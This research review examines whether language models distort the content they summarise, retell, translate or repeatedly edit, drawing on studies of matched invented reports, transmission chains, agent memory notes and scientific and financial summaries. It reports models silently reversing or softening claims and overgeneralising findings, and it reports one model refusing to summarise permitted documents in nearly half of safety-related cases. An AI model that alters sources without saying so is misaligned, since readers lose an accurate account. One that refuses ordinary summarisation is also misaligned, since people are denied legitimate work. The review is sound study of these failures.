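Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of new study reports instead of editing old documents, so the models had no original text to restore. In each pair, one report makes a claim that models accept and the other makes a claim that they reject. Models had to summarize each report in one sentence. The researchers tested 22 model versions from eight families, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

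Every model's summaries were less faithful when the claim conflicted with what the model accepted. This difference, the FaithGap, ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet had the largest gap, with 99 percent of its summaries faithful for claims it accepted and 67 percent for claims it rejected. Larger models often had larger gaps. For Llama-3.1, the gap was 7 points with 8 billion parameters and 26 points with 70 billion. On the contested political, moral and scientific claims that served as a control, at least 87 percent of each model's summaries were faithful.

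The matched design makes it very unlikely that ordinary carelessness explains the gap. But the gap includes refusals and open corrections as well as silent changes, and models with almost the same gap behaved very differently. The overall gap was 32 points for Claude Sonnet and 31 for one version of Tulu-3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers classed 386 of the pairs as safety-related because they involve dangerous health advice, false science or stereotypes. For the rejected claims in these pairs, Claude refused to write a summary in 47 percent of cases and silently reversed the claim in 1 percent, while the Tulu-3 model silently reversed the claim in 47 percent.

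Claude refused about 180 times on these documents alone, which accounts for more than half of the roughly 310 summaries counted against it. Unlike these refusals, Tulu-3's reversals are drift in the strictest sense.

The choice of claims also affects the results. Of the 940 rejected claims, 282 are stereotypes, such as one that calls an ethnic group lazy. A model may change such a claim because it has learned to avoid repeating offensive statements, rather than because the finding conflicts with its knowledge. Zahraei and colleagues tested this by training two versions of a model, one with examples of safe behavior and one without. Leaving out the examples raised faithfulness by up to 7.5 points on safety-related documents but lowered it slightly on facts and mathematics. Safety training therefore causes part of the gap, and the model's knowledge causes another part.

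A variation of the test estimates the second part by asking 19 open-weight model versions what the study had concluded. The average gap was 31 points for safety-related claims, 9.5 for facts and mathematics, and 0.5 for contested claims. The gap for facts and mathematics comes closest to measuring drift toward what the model already believes, but most of those documents concern mathematics, where a model can work out the right answer while it reads, without necessarily having held any belief beforehand.

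Tulu-3 silently reversed 6 percent of the safety-related claims after its developers had trained it on example answers. The rate rose to 47 percent after they used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the preferred one in each. Softened claims rose only from 2 to 5 percent. The researchers suggest that the preferred answers taught the model to avoid repeating harmful claims, but they note that the same examples might have had this effect with another training method.

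Asking a model to reason before writing often made the problem worse. The gap for the larger Llama-3.1 rose from 26 to 41 points. On 18 percent of the mathematics documents with a false result, GPT-4o solved the problem itself and reported its own answer. On 17 of 52 documents with a false fact, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, a grading model classed GPT-4o's reasoning as a silent override, meaning that GPT-4o changed or weakened the claim in its summary without first discussing whether it was true.

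The grader was another language model, and such graders can be biased. On 100 summaries, however, its faithfulness judgments always matched the majority view of five people. That check did not cover the labels for reasoning.

Claude's reasoning suggests another limit, because it often described the documents as parody or thought experiments. When it reasoned first, only 10 percent of its summaries of rejected claims were faithful, but the figure for accepted claims was also low, at 42 percent. A report that many institutions have proved the Earth to be flat is almost certainly fake, and a model that notices this is responding to the document as well as to its prior beliefs. To test how a model handles a surprising finding, researchers need one that a real study could have made.

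### Real posts and open objections

Zahraei and colleagues also had seven models summarize 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When the models weren't asked to reason first, between 37 and 46 percent of the summaries were unfaithful. But silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses. The models mostly softened the claims instead.

The researchers say this is because real posts assert their claims less forcefully than the invented studies did. The high rate of softening is hard to interpret because the posts had no matching versions with true claims for comparison. Writing "the author claims that garlic cures infections" (an invented example) may be ordinary good practice when summarizing an anonymous post. Even without that comparison, the near absence of silent reversals suggests that the high rates for invented documents don't carry over to everyday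 text.

More capable models may also be more likely to say openly that a source looks wrong. *Cited but Unused* (2026) gave models passages with altered facts and asked questions about them. Some answers gave the value from the passage, then the value from memory, and added that the source appeared to be wrong. Models below 7 billion parameters never answered this way, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so once, but such answers made up a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B.

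The study's original scoring looked only for the two values in the answer, so it discarded these cases as undecided. Tests on summaries could have a similar problem. Song and colleagues, for example, counted how many summaries contained the new name and not the old one. This works for BART, which doesn't comment on its sources, but it would fail a recent model's summary for helpfully noting the discrepancy.

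### Medical abstracts with reversed findings

A study of medical research points the other way. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) collected 81 meta-analyses, papers that combine the results of earlier studies. For each one, they gave models the title and the abstracts of the earlier studies, and asked for the conclusion. In one version, they reversed the factual claims in all the abstracts. Three language models then scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the meta-analysis's own.

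Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.16 when given the real abstracts, 2.10 when given only the title and left to rely on what it already knew, and 1.01 when given the reversed abstracts. OpenAI's o4-mini followed the same pattern, scoring 2.79, 2.00 and 1.19, and so did the five smaller models in the test.

The models' scores fell well below the title-only level, which suggests that the models mostly reported what the abstracts contained. If they had replaced the reversed findings with their own predictions, their scores should have stayed near that level. Ha and colleagues call reporting the reversed findings a critical vulnerability because they wanted models to reject false evidence, but it is the right behavior for a summarizer.

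The evidence is indirect, since we can't tell from a score against the true conclusion whether a summary was faithful to the false abstracts or just confused. An average score could also hide some cases of drift. The models also saw unusually strong evidence for the false conclusion, because a typical meta-analysis had 11 abstracts and the researchers had reversed all of them.

The difference from Zahraei's results may be due to how strong the models' prior beliefs were. Ha and colleagues avoided very well-known meta-analyses, and the low title-only scores suggest that the models had only weak expectations about the answers. Zahraei and colleagues chose claims that almost any model would reject. The invented vitamin trial falls between the two, because a reader would expect a different result but could believe this one. Realistic trial reports with matched expected and unexpected results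 would test that middle range and show whether recent models change such findings, soften them or report them as written.

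## Chains of retellings and rewrites by language models

A pull toward the model's prior can be too weak to detect in one summary but still add up over a chain of retellings, so several teams have run such chains with language models. Chains also occur in ordinary use, where one program may condense a news report, another rewrite the result for a newsletter, and a third answer questions from the newsletter.

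But a chain accumulates every kind of error, so a text can change a great deal without becoming more predictable. If the drift is toward the model's prior, chains that begin with different claims should end with similar ones, and the changes should bring the text closer to what the model would generate without the source.

### Which details ChatGPT kept

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT (January 2023 version) the material from five earlier experiments on people. They asked it to summarize each story, make it shorter and omit information if necessary. They then had it summarize its own summary with the same prompt, and repeated this once more. Each experiment had five chains of three steps, and they recorded which details of the original remained.

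| Details ChatGPT kept more often | Details it kept less often | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a gender stereotype: a wife cooks for a dinner party | Goes against it: she has drinks with friends beforehand | 6 |
| Negative: a girl on a flight sits near a man with a bad cold | Positive: she moves to business class | 12 |
| Social: a student has an affair with a professor | Not social: the student oversleeps and misses a lecture | 32 |
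| Threat: a running shoe can cause sprained ankles | Other points: the shoe's fabric may smell | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically impossible events in creation myths | Other content in the myths | 8 |

People had shown broadly the same preferences, but most of these preferences have little to do with what is expected. The prompt in the shoe experiment asked for information to help a friend who wanted to buy the product, so a good summary would keep the ankle warning. An affair with a professor is less expected than a missed lecture, yet ChatGPT kept it far more often, which is the opposite of drift. The main analysis pools impossible events, such as a character's chin hairs turning into spiders, with negative and social ones, so the 8-point gap doesn't show that strangeness made the impossible events more likely to be kept.

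Only the stereotype experiment clearly compares expected details with unexpected ones. The gap it found is small and comes from a single story, and ChatGPT may have kept the cooking because the dinner party is central to the plot. Repeating the test with the husband's and wife's roles swapped would help show whether the stereotype or the plot explains the gap. When Yoshi Kashima had chains of people retell the same story, their early retellings favored details that went against the stereotypes, whereas ChatGPT favored the stereotypical details from the first summary onward.

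The flight story also contains ambiguous events, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, who might be helping her or robbing her. ChatGPT's summaries mostly resolved the ambiguity negatively. This is closer to drift than an omission is, because the summary states something the source left open. But the researchers didn't measure which reading ChatGPT expected, and many people would also take the man for a thief.

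### Why the changes stopped after one retelling

ChatGPT made most of its changes in the first summary, and the next two were nearly stable. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, found the same pattern with 116 short stories. They gave the same instructions to chains of three people and chains of three ChatGPT accounts, then counted the new concepts in each retelling, treating synonyms as the same concept. In the human chains, 55 to 60 percent of the concepts were new at every step. ChatGPT shortened the stories sharply in its first retelling and then mostly swapped words for synonyms.

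One story describes a lonely old man whose wife is often away caring for their grandchild. He likes to talk politics with his neighbors, who aren't interested and make the excuse that they have work to do. In the human chain, the grandchild became ill, and by the third retelling the wife was staying away because she and her husband fought about politics. People had supplied a motive for her absence, as Bartlett's readers did for events that puzzled them. In ChatGPT's first version, the neighbors "politely decline due to work", which presents their excuse as a fact. The later versions kept that mistake and added little.

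Memory partly explains the difference between people and ChatGPT. The people read the story and then retold it on the next page without the text, whereas ChatGPT had the text in its prompt. Breithaupt and colleagues interpret the new concepts as creativity, but some must come from forgetting or careless reading.

ChatGPT made one large change and then almost stopped, which doesn't fit slow convergence to a prior. In the weighted-average model of retelling, each step closes the same fraction of the remaining distance. If the first retelling goes halfway to the prior, the second should cover another quarter of the original distance and the third an eighth. A chain that reached the prior in one step would also stop changing, but then stories with different content should have become alike. Instead, readers' ratings show that happy stories stayed happy and sad ones stayed sad.

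Repeated retelling is more like rounding, which turns 3.7 into 4 and 8.2 into 8. Rounding again changes nothing, and the two numbers don't converge. Similarly, once a model has made a text short and plain, retelling it again changes little. The first step could still be biased, as the neighbors' excuse shows, so a stable chain doesn't prove that the first summary was faithful. Three steps are also too few to rule out a slow pull toward the prior. At 1 percent per step, a chain would have moved only 3 percent of the way.

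### Where longer chains end up

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They began with 20 human-written texts and gave each chain one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. At every step, they measured the text's toxicity (how rude or hostile it was), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

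They were looking for *attractors*, values that chains approach from many different starting points. To find them, they fitted a straight line to the results for each property:

value after 50 steps = *a* + *s* × value at the start

position of the attractor = *a* / (1 − *s*)

strength of the attractor = 1 − *s*

Suppose a text's reading difficulty after 50 steps, in years of schooling, is 6 + 0.5 × its starting value. The attractor is then at 12 years, with a strength of 0.5. A text that starts at 20 would be at 16 after 50 steps and 14 after 100, and a text that starts at 8 would rise to 10 and then 11. Differences between texts persist at a strength of 0 and vanish at a strength of 1.

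The instruction had a large effect on attraction, which was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. This makes sense, because a paraphrase has to repeat what the original said, unlike a continuation. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and fell quickly to almost zero. Rephrasing mostly preserved the range of positive and negative texts.

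A model's text after one step was a poor guide to its text after several. When models wrote new texts inspired by the previous ones, Mistral 7B's were at first less toxic than those of the smaller version of Llama 3, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic. By the end of the chains, GPT-3.5 had made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini had made them longer.

Perez and colleagues deliberately don't call an attractor a prior. In the Bayesian theory, a chain converges to the learner's prior beliefs, but an attractor can have any cause. Developers train chatbots to avoid rude language, so insults could disappear from a chain even if the model confidently predicted that the next speaker would be rude. The study measures tone and form, so it shows that models change these in consistent ways, but not that they shift a text's claims toward their own beliefs.

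*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) is a newer study that also tracks facts and uses longer chains, with Gemini 3 Flash run for 100 steps. Each prompt presented the text as a message from another AI agent and asked the model to share the important parts with the next one. One source was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details through 100 separate chains.

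On average, about 9 of the 26 details survived. Most losses came in the first 20 steps, and then the chains leveled off at about 50 words. The city's name always survived, while quotations, percentages and hedged statements usually disappeared within a few steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains deleted details rather than replacing them with generic content. That is evidence against drift in the strict sense, at least for an article with nothing very surprising in it. The study doesn't show whether an unexpected detail would have disappeared sooner than an ordinary one of the same kind.

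Certainty behaved differently, moving toward a middle level whether a text began cautious or confident. The researchers wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from "speculative" to "mathematical fact", and scored how assertive each was from 0 to 10. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps they had all settled near 4.4, and the range had shrunk from 4.8 points to 0.6, a strength of roughly 0.9 on Perez's scale.

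These chains show the first sign of drift, since texts that differed at the start ended up nearly the same. It is less clear whether they moved toward something the model believes. A model with no opinion about sweeteners could make the texts converge by deleting "perhaps" from one and "undeniably" from another, which leaves the same plain sentence. All ten texts were also about one topic. If chains about smoking and lung cancer settled at a higher level of certainty than chains about sweeteners, that would suggest that the model's knowledge sets the level.

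The most assertive texts moved 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.7 for the most cautious ones. The researchers see this as a sign that the model penalizes overclaiming more than excessive caution. But the assertive texts also started further from 4.4, so they had more distance to cover.

A third text, about data privacy, presented three views that people hold and acknowledged that each has costs. Here the chains did replace content, turning the disagreement into a framework, often with numbered points that the original lacked. By a keyword count, the final texts kept an average of only 0.9 of the three views, and 41 percent no longer mentioned any trade-off. The result resembles a typical chatbot answer, which is a kind of drift toward the model's usual way of writing. The final texts still took few positions of their own, so the form of the discussion changed most.

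### Repeated translation

Translation, unlike summarizing, should preserve everything in a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. To measure how accurate each version remained, they split it into single claims and had another model check what share of them the original supported.

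On news articles, accuracy fell four to five times as fast when the other language was Thai as when it was French. The researchers suggest this is because the models were trained on less Thai. Loops that passed through several languages did worst. With French, Thai, Chinese and German in each round, the original supported only about 5 percent of the claims after ten rounds.

One article began with a lorry driver who received a fine after a load of slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. The Thai chain changed it as follows:

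| Round | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | A slab falls off the lorry and damages a car worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus receives a $50,000 fine after a large rock falls from it |
| 50 | A bus receives $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it, and there is an explosion |
| 100 | A small car receives the compensation |

Some of these changes replaced details with more familiar ones. Dollars are probably more common than pounds in the models' training text, and "large rock" is a more general term than "slab". But a bus that pays a fine is stranger than a driver who does, and nothing in the original suggests an explosion. Bartlett's chains made "The War of the Ghosts" more sensible in places, whereas this chain made an ordinary accident absurd. Most of its changes look like mistranslations and later attempts to make sense of them. The study counts how many claims became inaccurate but doesn't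 measure whether the new ones were more probable.

A bridge language close to English, a strict prompt not to add, omit or modify any detail, and a low *temperature* all limited the distortion. Temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than the most probable one. With the temperature almost at zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. A model that always picks the most probable word gives the same output for the same input, so once a text comes back from translation unchanged, later rounds won't change it.

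Rephrasing was less stable. When Mohamed and colleagues had models reword 30 news articles 100 times and told them to preserve the full meaning, accuracy kept falling and hadn't clearly leveled off by the end. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the prompts didn't ask them to shorten anything. A model can always reword a text again, so each step brings a new chance of error, but it can leave a text unchanged once it is short enough.

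### Using a chain to measure a prior

If a chain of Bayesian learners ends at their prior, a researcher can run one to find out what the prior is. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, researchers did this with GPT-4, using 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity. To find out how long it expects men to live, they proceeded as follows:

1. Start with a lifespan of 150 years, and draw a random age between 1 and 150.
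2. Tell GPT-4 that a man is that old, and ask how long he will live.
3. Draw a new age between 1 and the answer, and repeat.

Drawing the age evenly from the lifespan mimics meeting a man at a random moment in his life. In a hypothetical run that starts with a lifespan of 150, the first age drawn is 90, and GPT-4 predicts that the man will live to 95. The next age, drawn from 1 to 95, is 31, and GPT-4 predicts 78. The third age is 12, and it predicts 77. A boy's age gives almost no information about when he will die, so the last prediction depends almost entirely on GPT-4's prior expectation of how long men live, and the initial 150 no longer has any influence.

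Answers about lifespans settled after about two rounds, and answers about film earnings after about eleven. GPT-4's most common answers matched those from earlier chains of people. The method also worked for questions that GPT-4 tended to avoid when asked directly. Chains about the arrival of superhuman AI started from the year 2200 and ended with a median of 2042.

The results for coins are harder to interpret. GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated how many heads the same coin would give in 100, and its estimate set the odds for the next ten flips. The estimates gradually piled up near 0 and 100 percent. The study concludes that GPT-4, like people, has a prior that favors very lopsided coins, but a model that simply repeated the share of heads it had just seen would produce the same pattern. If all ten flips in a round came up heads, that model would answer 100 percent, and every later flip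 would also be heads. With the study's starting odds of 30, 50 and 70 percent, about two-thirds of such chains would be stuck at 0 or 100 percent after 12 rounds. In Bayesian terms, copying the observed share is equivalent to having an extreme prior, but calling it a belief about coins would be misleading.

These chains reveal a model's prior because the model isn't given the answer and has to guess. A summarizer has the answer in its prompt, so the method can't show whether the model's expectation would get into a summary. Researchers could still use it to establish what a model expects before testing it with matched documents.

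Models can also form a chain through training. For *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, researchers had two small models write 50,000 passages, trained fresh copies of the original models on them, and repeated this for ten generations. Because every generation started from a fresh copy, only the text carried changes forward. Rare grammatical forms disappeared before common ones, and verbs became more regular. The match between sentences' form and their meaning improved for about three generations and then declined. Keeping a random 70 percent of the passages each time didn't prevent the decline, but keeping the 70 percent that best conveyed their content to another model did. The changes clearly favored what was already common, but they affected the language as a whole, not what a particular document claimed.

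### Agents that rewrite files and notes

People increasingly let models edit the same documents many times without checking each change. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. Each editing task was paired with one that undid it. For example, a model might split an organization's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back by date in a new session. A model that made no mistakes would recover the original ledger. A program for each field scored how closely the result matched the original, from 0 to 100.

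After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73 and GPT-5.4 scored 72. The 19 models lost about 50 points on average. In a longer test, GPT-5.4 fell to 59 after 100 edits and still hadn't leveled off. ChatGPT's retellings could settle because each step repeated the same task, but these edits repeatedly required the model to take the document apart and rebuild it. Restructuring a whole document did more damage than making local changes, much as models answering questions had more trouble combining facts than copying them.

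Laban and colleagues also separated deletion from alteration by counting items, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after each pair of edits. They attributed any drop in the count to deletion and the rest of the damage to alteration. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while leading models mostly altered it. Alteration is more dangerous in that a reader may notice a missing page but not a changed number. The method misses some deletions, however. If a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the count stays the same and the damage is attributed to alteration.

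Drift would show up in the altered content, but the study doesn't record whether the changes moved toward what the model already believed. The timing of the losses suggests that much of the damage had another cause. The leading models often returned a document nearly intact and then lost 10 points or more in a single pair of edits, whereas a steady pull toward the prior would produce small losses in almost every round. These large drops made up 81 to 86 percent of the three leading models' total losses. Researchers could use the same setup to test for drift by adding matched documents, such as two versions of a recipe, one with 200 grams of butter and the other with 800. They could then check whether 800 turns into 200 more often than 200 turns into 800.

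Other agents keep notes on what they have learned from past tasks and rewrite them as they go. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that such notes often help at first and then become less useful. In one test, GPT-5.4 began with 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without notes. It wrote lessons from the correct solutions and updated them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles, or 52.6 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 54 percent as the failure rate, but the results show that this is roughly the share it still solved.) When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

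A model might do worse on a repeat test only because it was lucky the first time, so Zhang and colleagues ran ten trials on a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved at least once without notes. Its average success rate was 58.5 percent without notes and 38.5 percent after ten rounds of rewriting. Newer models declined less when they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 went from 78 percent without notes to a peak of 80, then fell to 68 after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40 percent to 58, then fell to 48, which was still better than its score without notes.

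To find out which part of the process did the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes.

| How GPT-5.4 updated its notes | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
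| Kept the full records of past tasks instead | 76.6% |

Forbidding rewrites while still allowing deletions raised the success rate by about 21 points. When the model could only add notes, hiding the old ones raised it by 20 points. Earlier notes therefore biased later ones, as an expectation would, but the model formed this expectation during the task, not in its original training.

The notes also went wrong in several ways. Some lost the conditions under which a lesson applied, so advice about moving an object got in the way when the task was to clean it first, much as specific details gave way to a general outline in Bartlett's chains. But when the puzzles were all of one kind, the notes became too specific and failed on slight variations. Other notes combined lessons from unrelated puzzles. The researchers measured how many tasks the agents solved, but a note can be useless without being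 closer to the model's prior beliefs. To show drift, they would have to compare each changed lesson with the advice the model would have given before it saw any of the puzzles.

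## Summaries of real papers, reports and stories

Experiments with altered documents and retelling chains used mostly artificial texts. Audits check summaries of real, unaltered texts, such as journal articles, company reports and short stories, but they rarely record the model's prior expectations about a text's content. An audit can therefore show that summaries distort their sources in a consistent direction, but not that those expectations are the cause.

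### Broader claims in summaries of research

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts and 600 summarized full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. The researchers looked for three changes that make a result sound broader than it did in the source.

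| Change | In the abstract | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| A result about particular patients becomes a general rule | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin resulted in more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations |
| Past tense becomes present | Drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
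| A description becomes advice | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet | The diet "should be considered" |

They coded a text as *generalized* if any of its claims about results took one of these broader forms, and otherwise as *restricted*. Because broad wording is often justified, they checked only whether a summary was broader than its source, not whether the evidence supported the wording. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know which came from models, recoded 100 of them and mostly agreed.

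For the 100 medical abstracts, the next table gives the share of texts with a generalized conclusion. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
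| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Most of the changes made claims broader. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed 3. Claude 2 was an exception, broadening 10 of the full 200 abstracts and narrowing 13.

Peters and Chin-Yee report these differences as odds ratios, which can sound larger than the change in percentages. The original abstracts' share of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, and Llama 3.3's share of 89 percent means odds of about 8 to 1. Llama 3.3's odds are therefore about 32 times as high, although its share is only four and a half times as large. The study's own odds ratio for Llama 3.3, adjusted for other factors, is 39. For all models and abstracts together, the odds ratio was 2.

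For the full articles, the researchers also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for doctors. Their conclusions weren't significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were 6.7 times those for the articles and 4.9 times those for the human summaries. Experts writing for other experts are a demanding comparison, though, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a university press office has more reason to exaggerate.

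The accuracy prompt made generalized summaries more likely, with an odds ratio of 1.9 compared with the simple prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an "ironic rebound", in which trying not to think of something brings it to mind, but they didn't test this. The prompt might also have produced longer summaries, which have more chances to include a broad claim. A single broad claim makes a whole summary count as generalized, and the analysis didn't adjust for length.

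The differences between models are less clear than the study's conclusions imply. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because none of its versions differed significantly from the originals, and they say ChatGPT-4.5 did. But the shares for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 were 40 and 41 percent, and neither result passes the stricter threshold in the study's methods section. Peters and Chin-Yee also report that newer models did worse. This holds for ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but with the simple prompt, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers tested the newer models in March 2025, so any trend may have changed since.

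In a reply called *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch describes the study as careful but advises readers to be somewhat skeptical of its conclusions. He notes that it defines overgeneralization very specifically. In the published breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that became generalized equals the number that switched from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. The main score for these models therefore amounts to a count of tense changes, although summaries also dropped limits on who had been studied. "Was associated" and "is associated" differ in meaning, but many readers would hardly notice the change.

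### Why the claims become broader

A model's beliefs about the finding are one possible cause. A model that already accepts that weight-loss surgery lowers the risk of cancer has some reason to write that the surgery "is associated" with a lower risk. If this is the cause, models should broaden expected findings more than surprising ones. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't sort findings by how expected they were. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Patricia Thaine, the head of an AI company, said that future studies should test which types of claims models overgeneralize most. The coffee study shows that models can also broaden a finding of no effect, but it is one example, and the model may have expected that result.

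Models could also believe, more generally, that published findings are reliable. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions more highly than both laypeople and experts did, and suggests that models may overuse broad statements because they find them too credible. That belief would lead models to broaden surprising and unsurprising findings alike, so its effect would be hard to distinguish from a habit of style.

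If style causes the change, it should depend on the source's wording, not its findings. Peters and Chin-Yee's counts allow a rough test. Subtracting the medical abstracts from the full set gives the figures for the multidisciplinary journals.

| Texts with a generalized conclusion, simple prompt | Medical journals | Multidisciplinary journals |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 88% |
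| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 91% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | 83% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | 86% |

Almost all the broadening happened in the medical abstracts. Leading medical journals prefer to report results in the past tense, and models often rewrote them in the present tense that other journals use. The multidisciplinary abstracts were already broad, and two models made them slightly narrower overall. This looks like drift toward a prior about how scientists word their findings rather than about what is true. But the two groups also covered different topics, and the multidisciplinary abstracts had little room to become broader.

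In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models inherit this style from their training texts, since scientists also overgeneralize. Another suggestion is that models learn it because the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable.

*SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine learning abstracts after researchers began writing with language models, while assertive words such as "show" and "prove" stayed at about 9.3. The paper describes this as consistent with models removing signs of uncertainty from text they help write, although the field's own writing habits may have changed too.

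When Peters and Chin-Yee set the temperature to zero, so that models nearly always picked the most probable word, the odds of a generalized conclusion fell by 76 percent. This result doesn't fit the explanation that broad wording is simply a habit of style. If broad wording were simply the most probable wording for these models, it should have become more common.

The need to save space probably also explains some of the missing details. Leaving out "for osteoarthritis" and "within 90 days" makes a summary shorter and its claim broader. But human summaries of similar length in *NEJM Journal Watch* weren't as broad, which suggests that saving space isn't the whole explanation. It probably doesn't explain the change in tense that dominates the score, since changing "did not" to "does not" saves no space.

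The evidence therefore favors style over beliefs about particular findings, though only indirectly.

### Missing caveats in company reports

A summary can also mislead by leaving out what a reader needs to interpret a correct fact. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 597 documents from large American companies in the S&P 100 index. About half were sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss their results, and the rest were transcripts of calls with investors. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4 percent of its original length.

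Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the full document or the bullet points. They estimated the probabilities that the company's shares would fall more than 5 percent over the next quarter, rise more than 5 percent, or end up in between. The researchers counted a flip when the most probable outcome differed between the full document and the bullet points. A model's most probable outcome may also change when it reads the same text twice, so they measured how often that happened.

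| | Filings | Investor calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flips after rereading the full document | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Flips after reading the bullet points | 31.5% | 24.9% |

Lee and colleagues had a model split each document into facts and label each one as a headline result, context or boilerplate, to find out what was missing from the summaries. Context included comparisons, caveats and anything that offset a headline result. It made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but only 9 percent of those in the bullet points. The investor calls were shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

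The researchers then added omitted facts back to summaries that had caused a flip. For filings, adding back missing context restored the original judgment in 37 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. The missing context therefore caused some of the flips. The difference was smaller for investor calls.

On one call, managers at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said they couldn't yet estimate how much business they might get from Golden Dome, an American missile defense program. They also warned that older programs could still cause problems. GPT-5.4-mini's summary listed Golden Dome as one of the "main new upside" items and left out the warning. Gemini judged the full document neutral, but after reading this summary it predicted that the shares would rise.

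This is a serious loss of information, but it's weak evidence of drift. The basic prompt required exactly one fact per bullet point, so including a caveat could mean leaving out a headline result. With a different prompt that called for keeping the comparisons and caveats that gave each point its meaning, flips for filings fell to 21.2 percent. Using 40 bullet points instead of 20 reduced the shift in estimated probabilities, but flips remained well above the rereading rate.

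Some models' summaries made companies look better and others made them look worse. On average, two models' summaries led to the same judgment for only about 75 percent of documents. If the models shared a belief about each company, their summaries should have all pushed the judgment the same way. Each model could have its own view of a company, but Lee and colleagues didn't ask the models for their views before the test. The judges were also models, so human analysts might react differently.

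### Changes in tone and emphasis

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured how often summaries changed the tone of their sources. They had four older, mostly small models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews, and had GPT-4o-mini label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.9 percent of cases, nearly always to or from neutral. No model turned more than 2.2 percent of either collection from positive to negative or the reverse.

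The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral. An enthusiastic review may become a calm list of features, which fits a chatbot's usual tone and needn't reflect any belief about the product. In the interviews, summaries moved from negative to neutral in 9 to 13 percent of cases and from neutral to negative in 7 to 9 percent. Movement in both directions suggests that many of these texts were borderline, so a small change in wording was enough to change the label.

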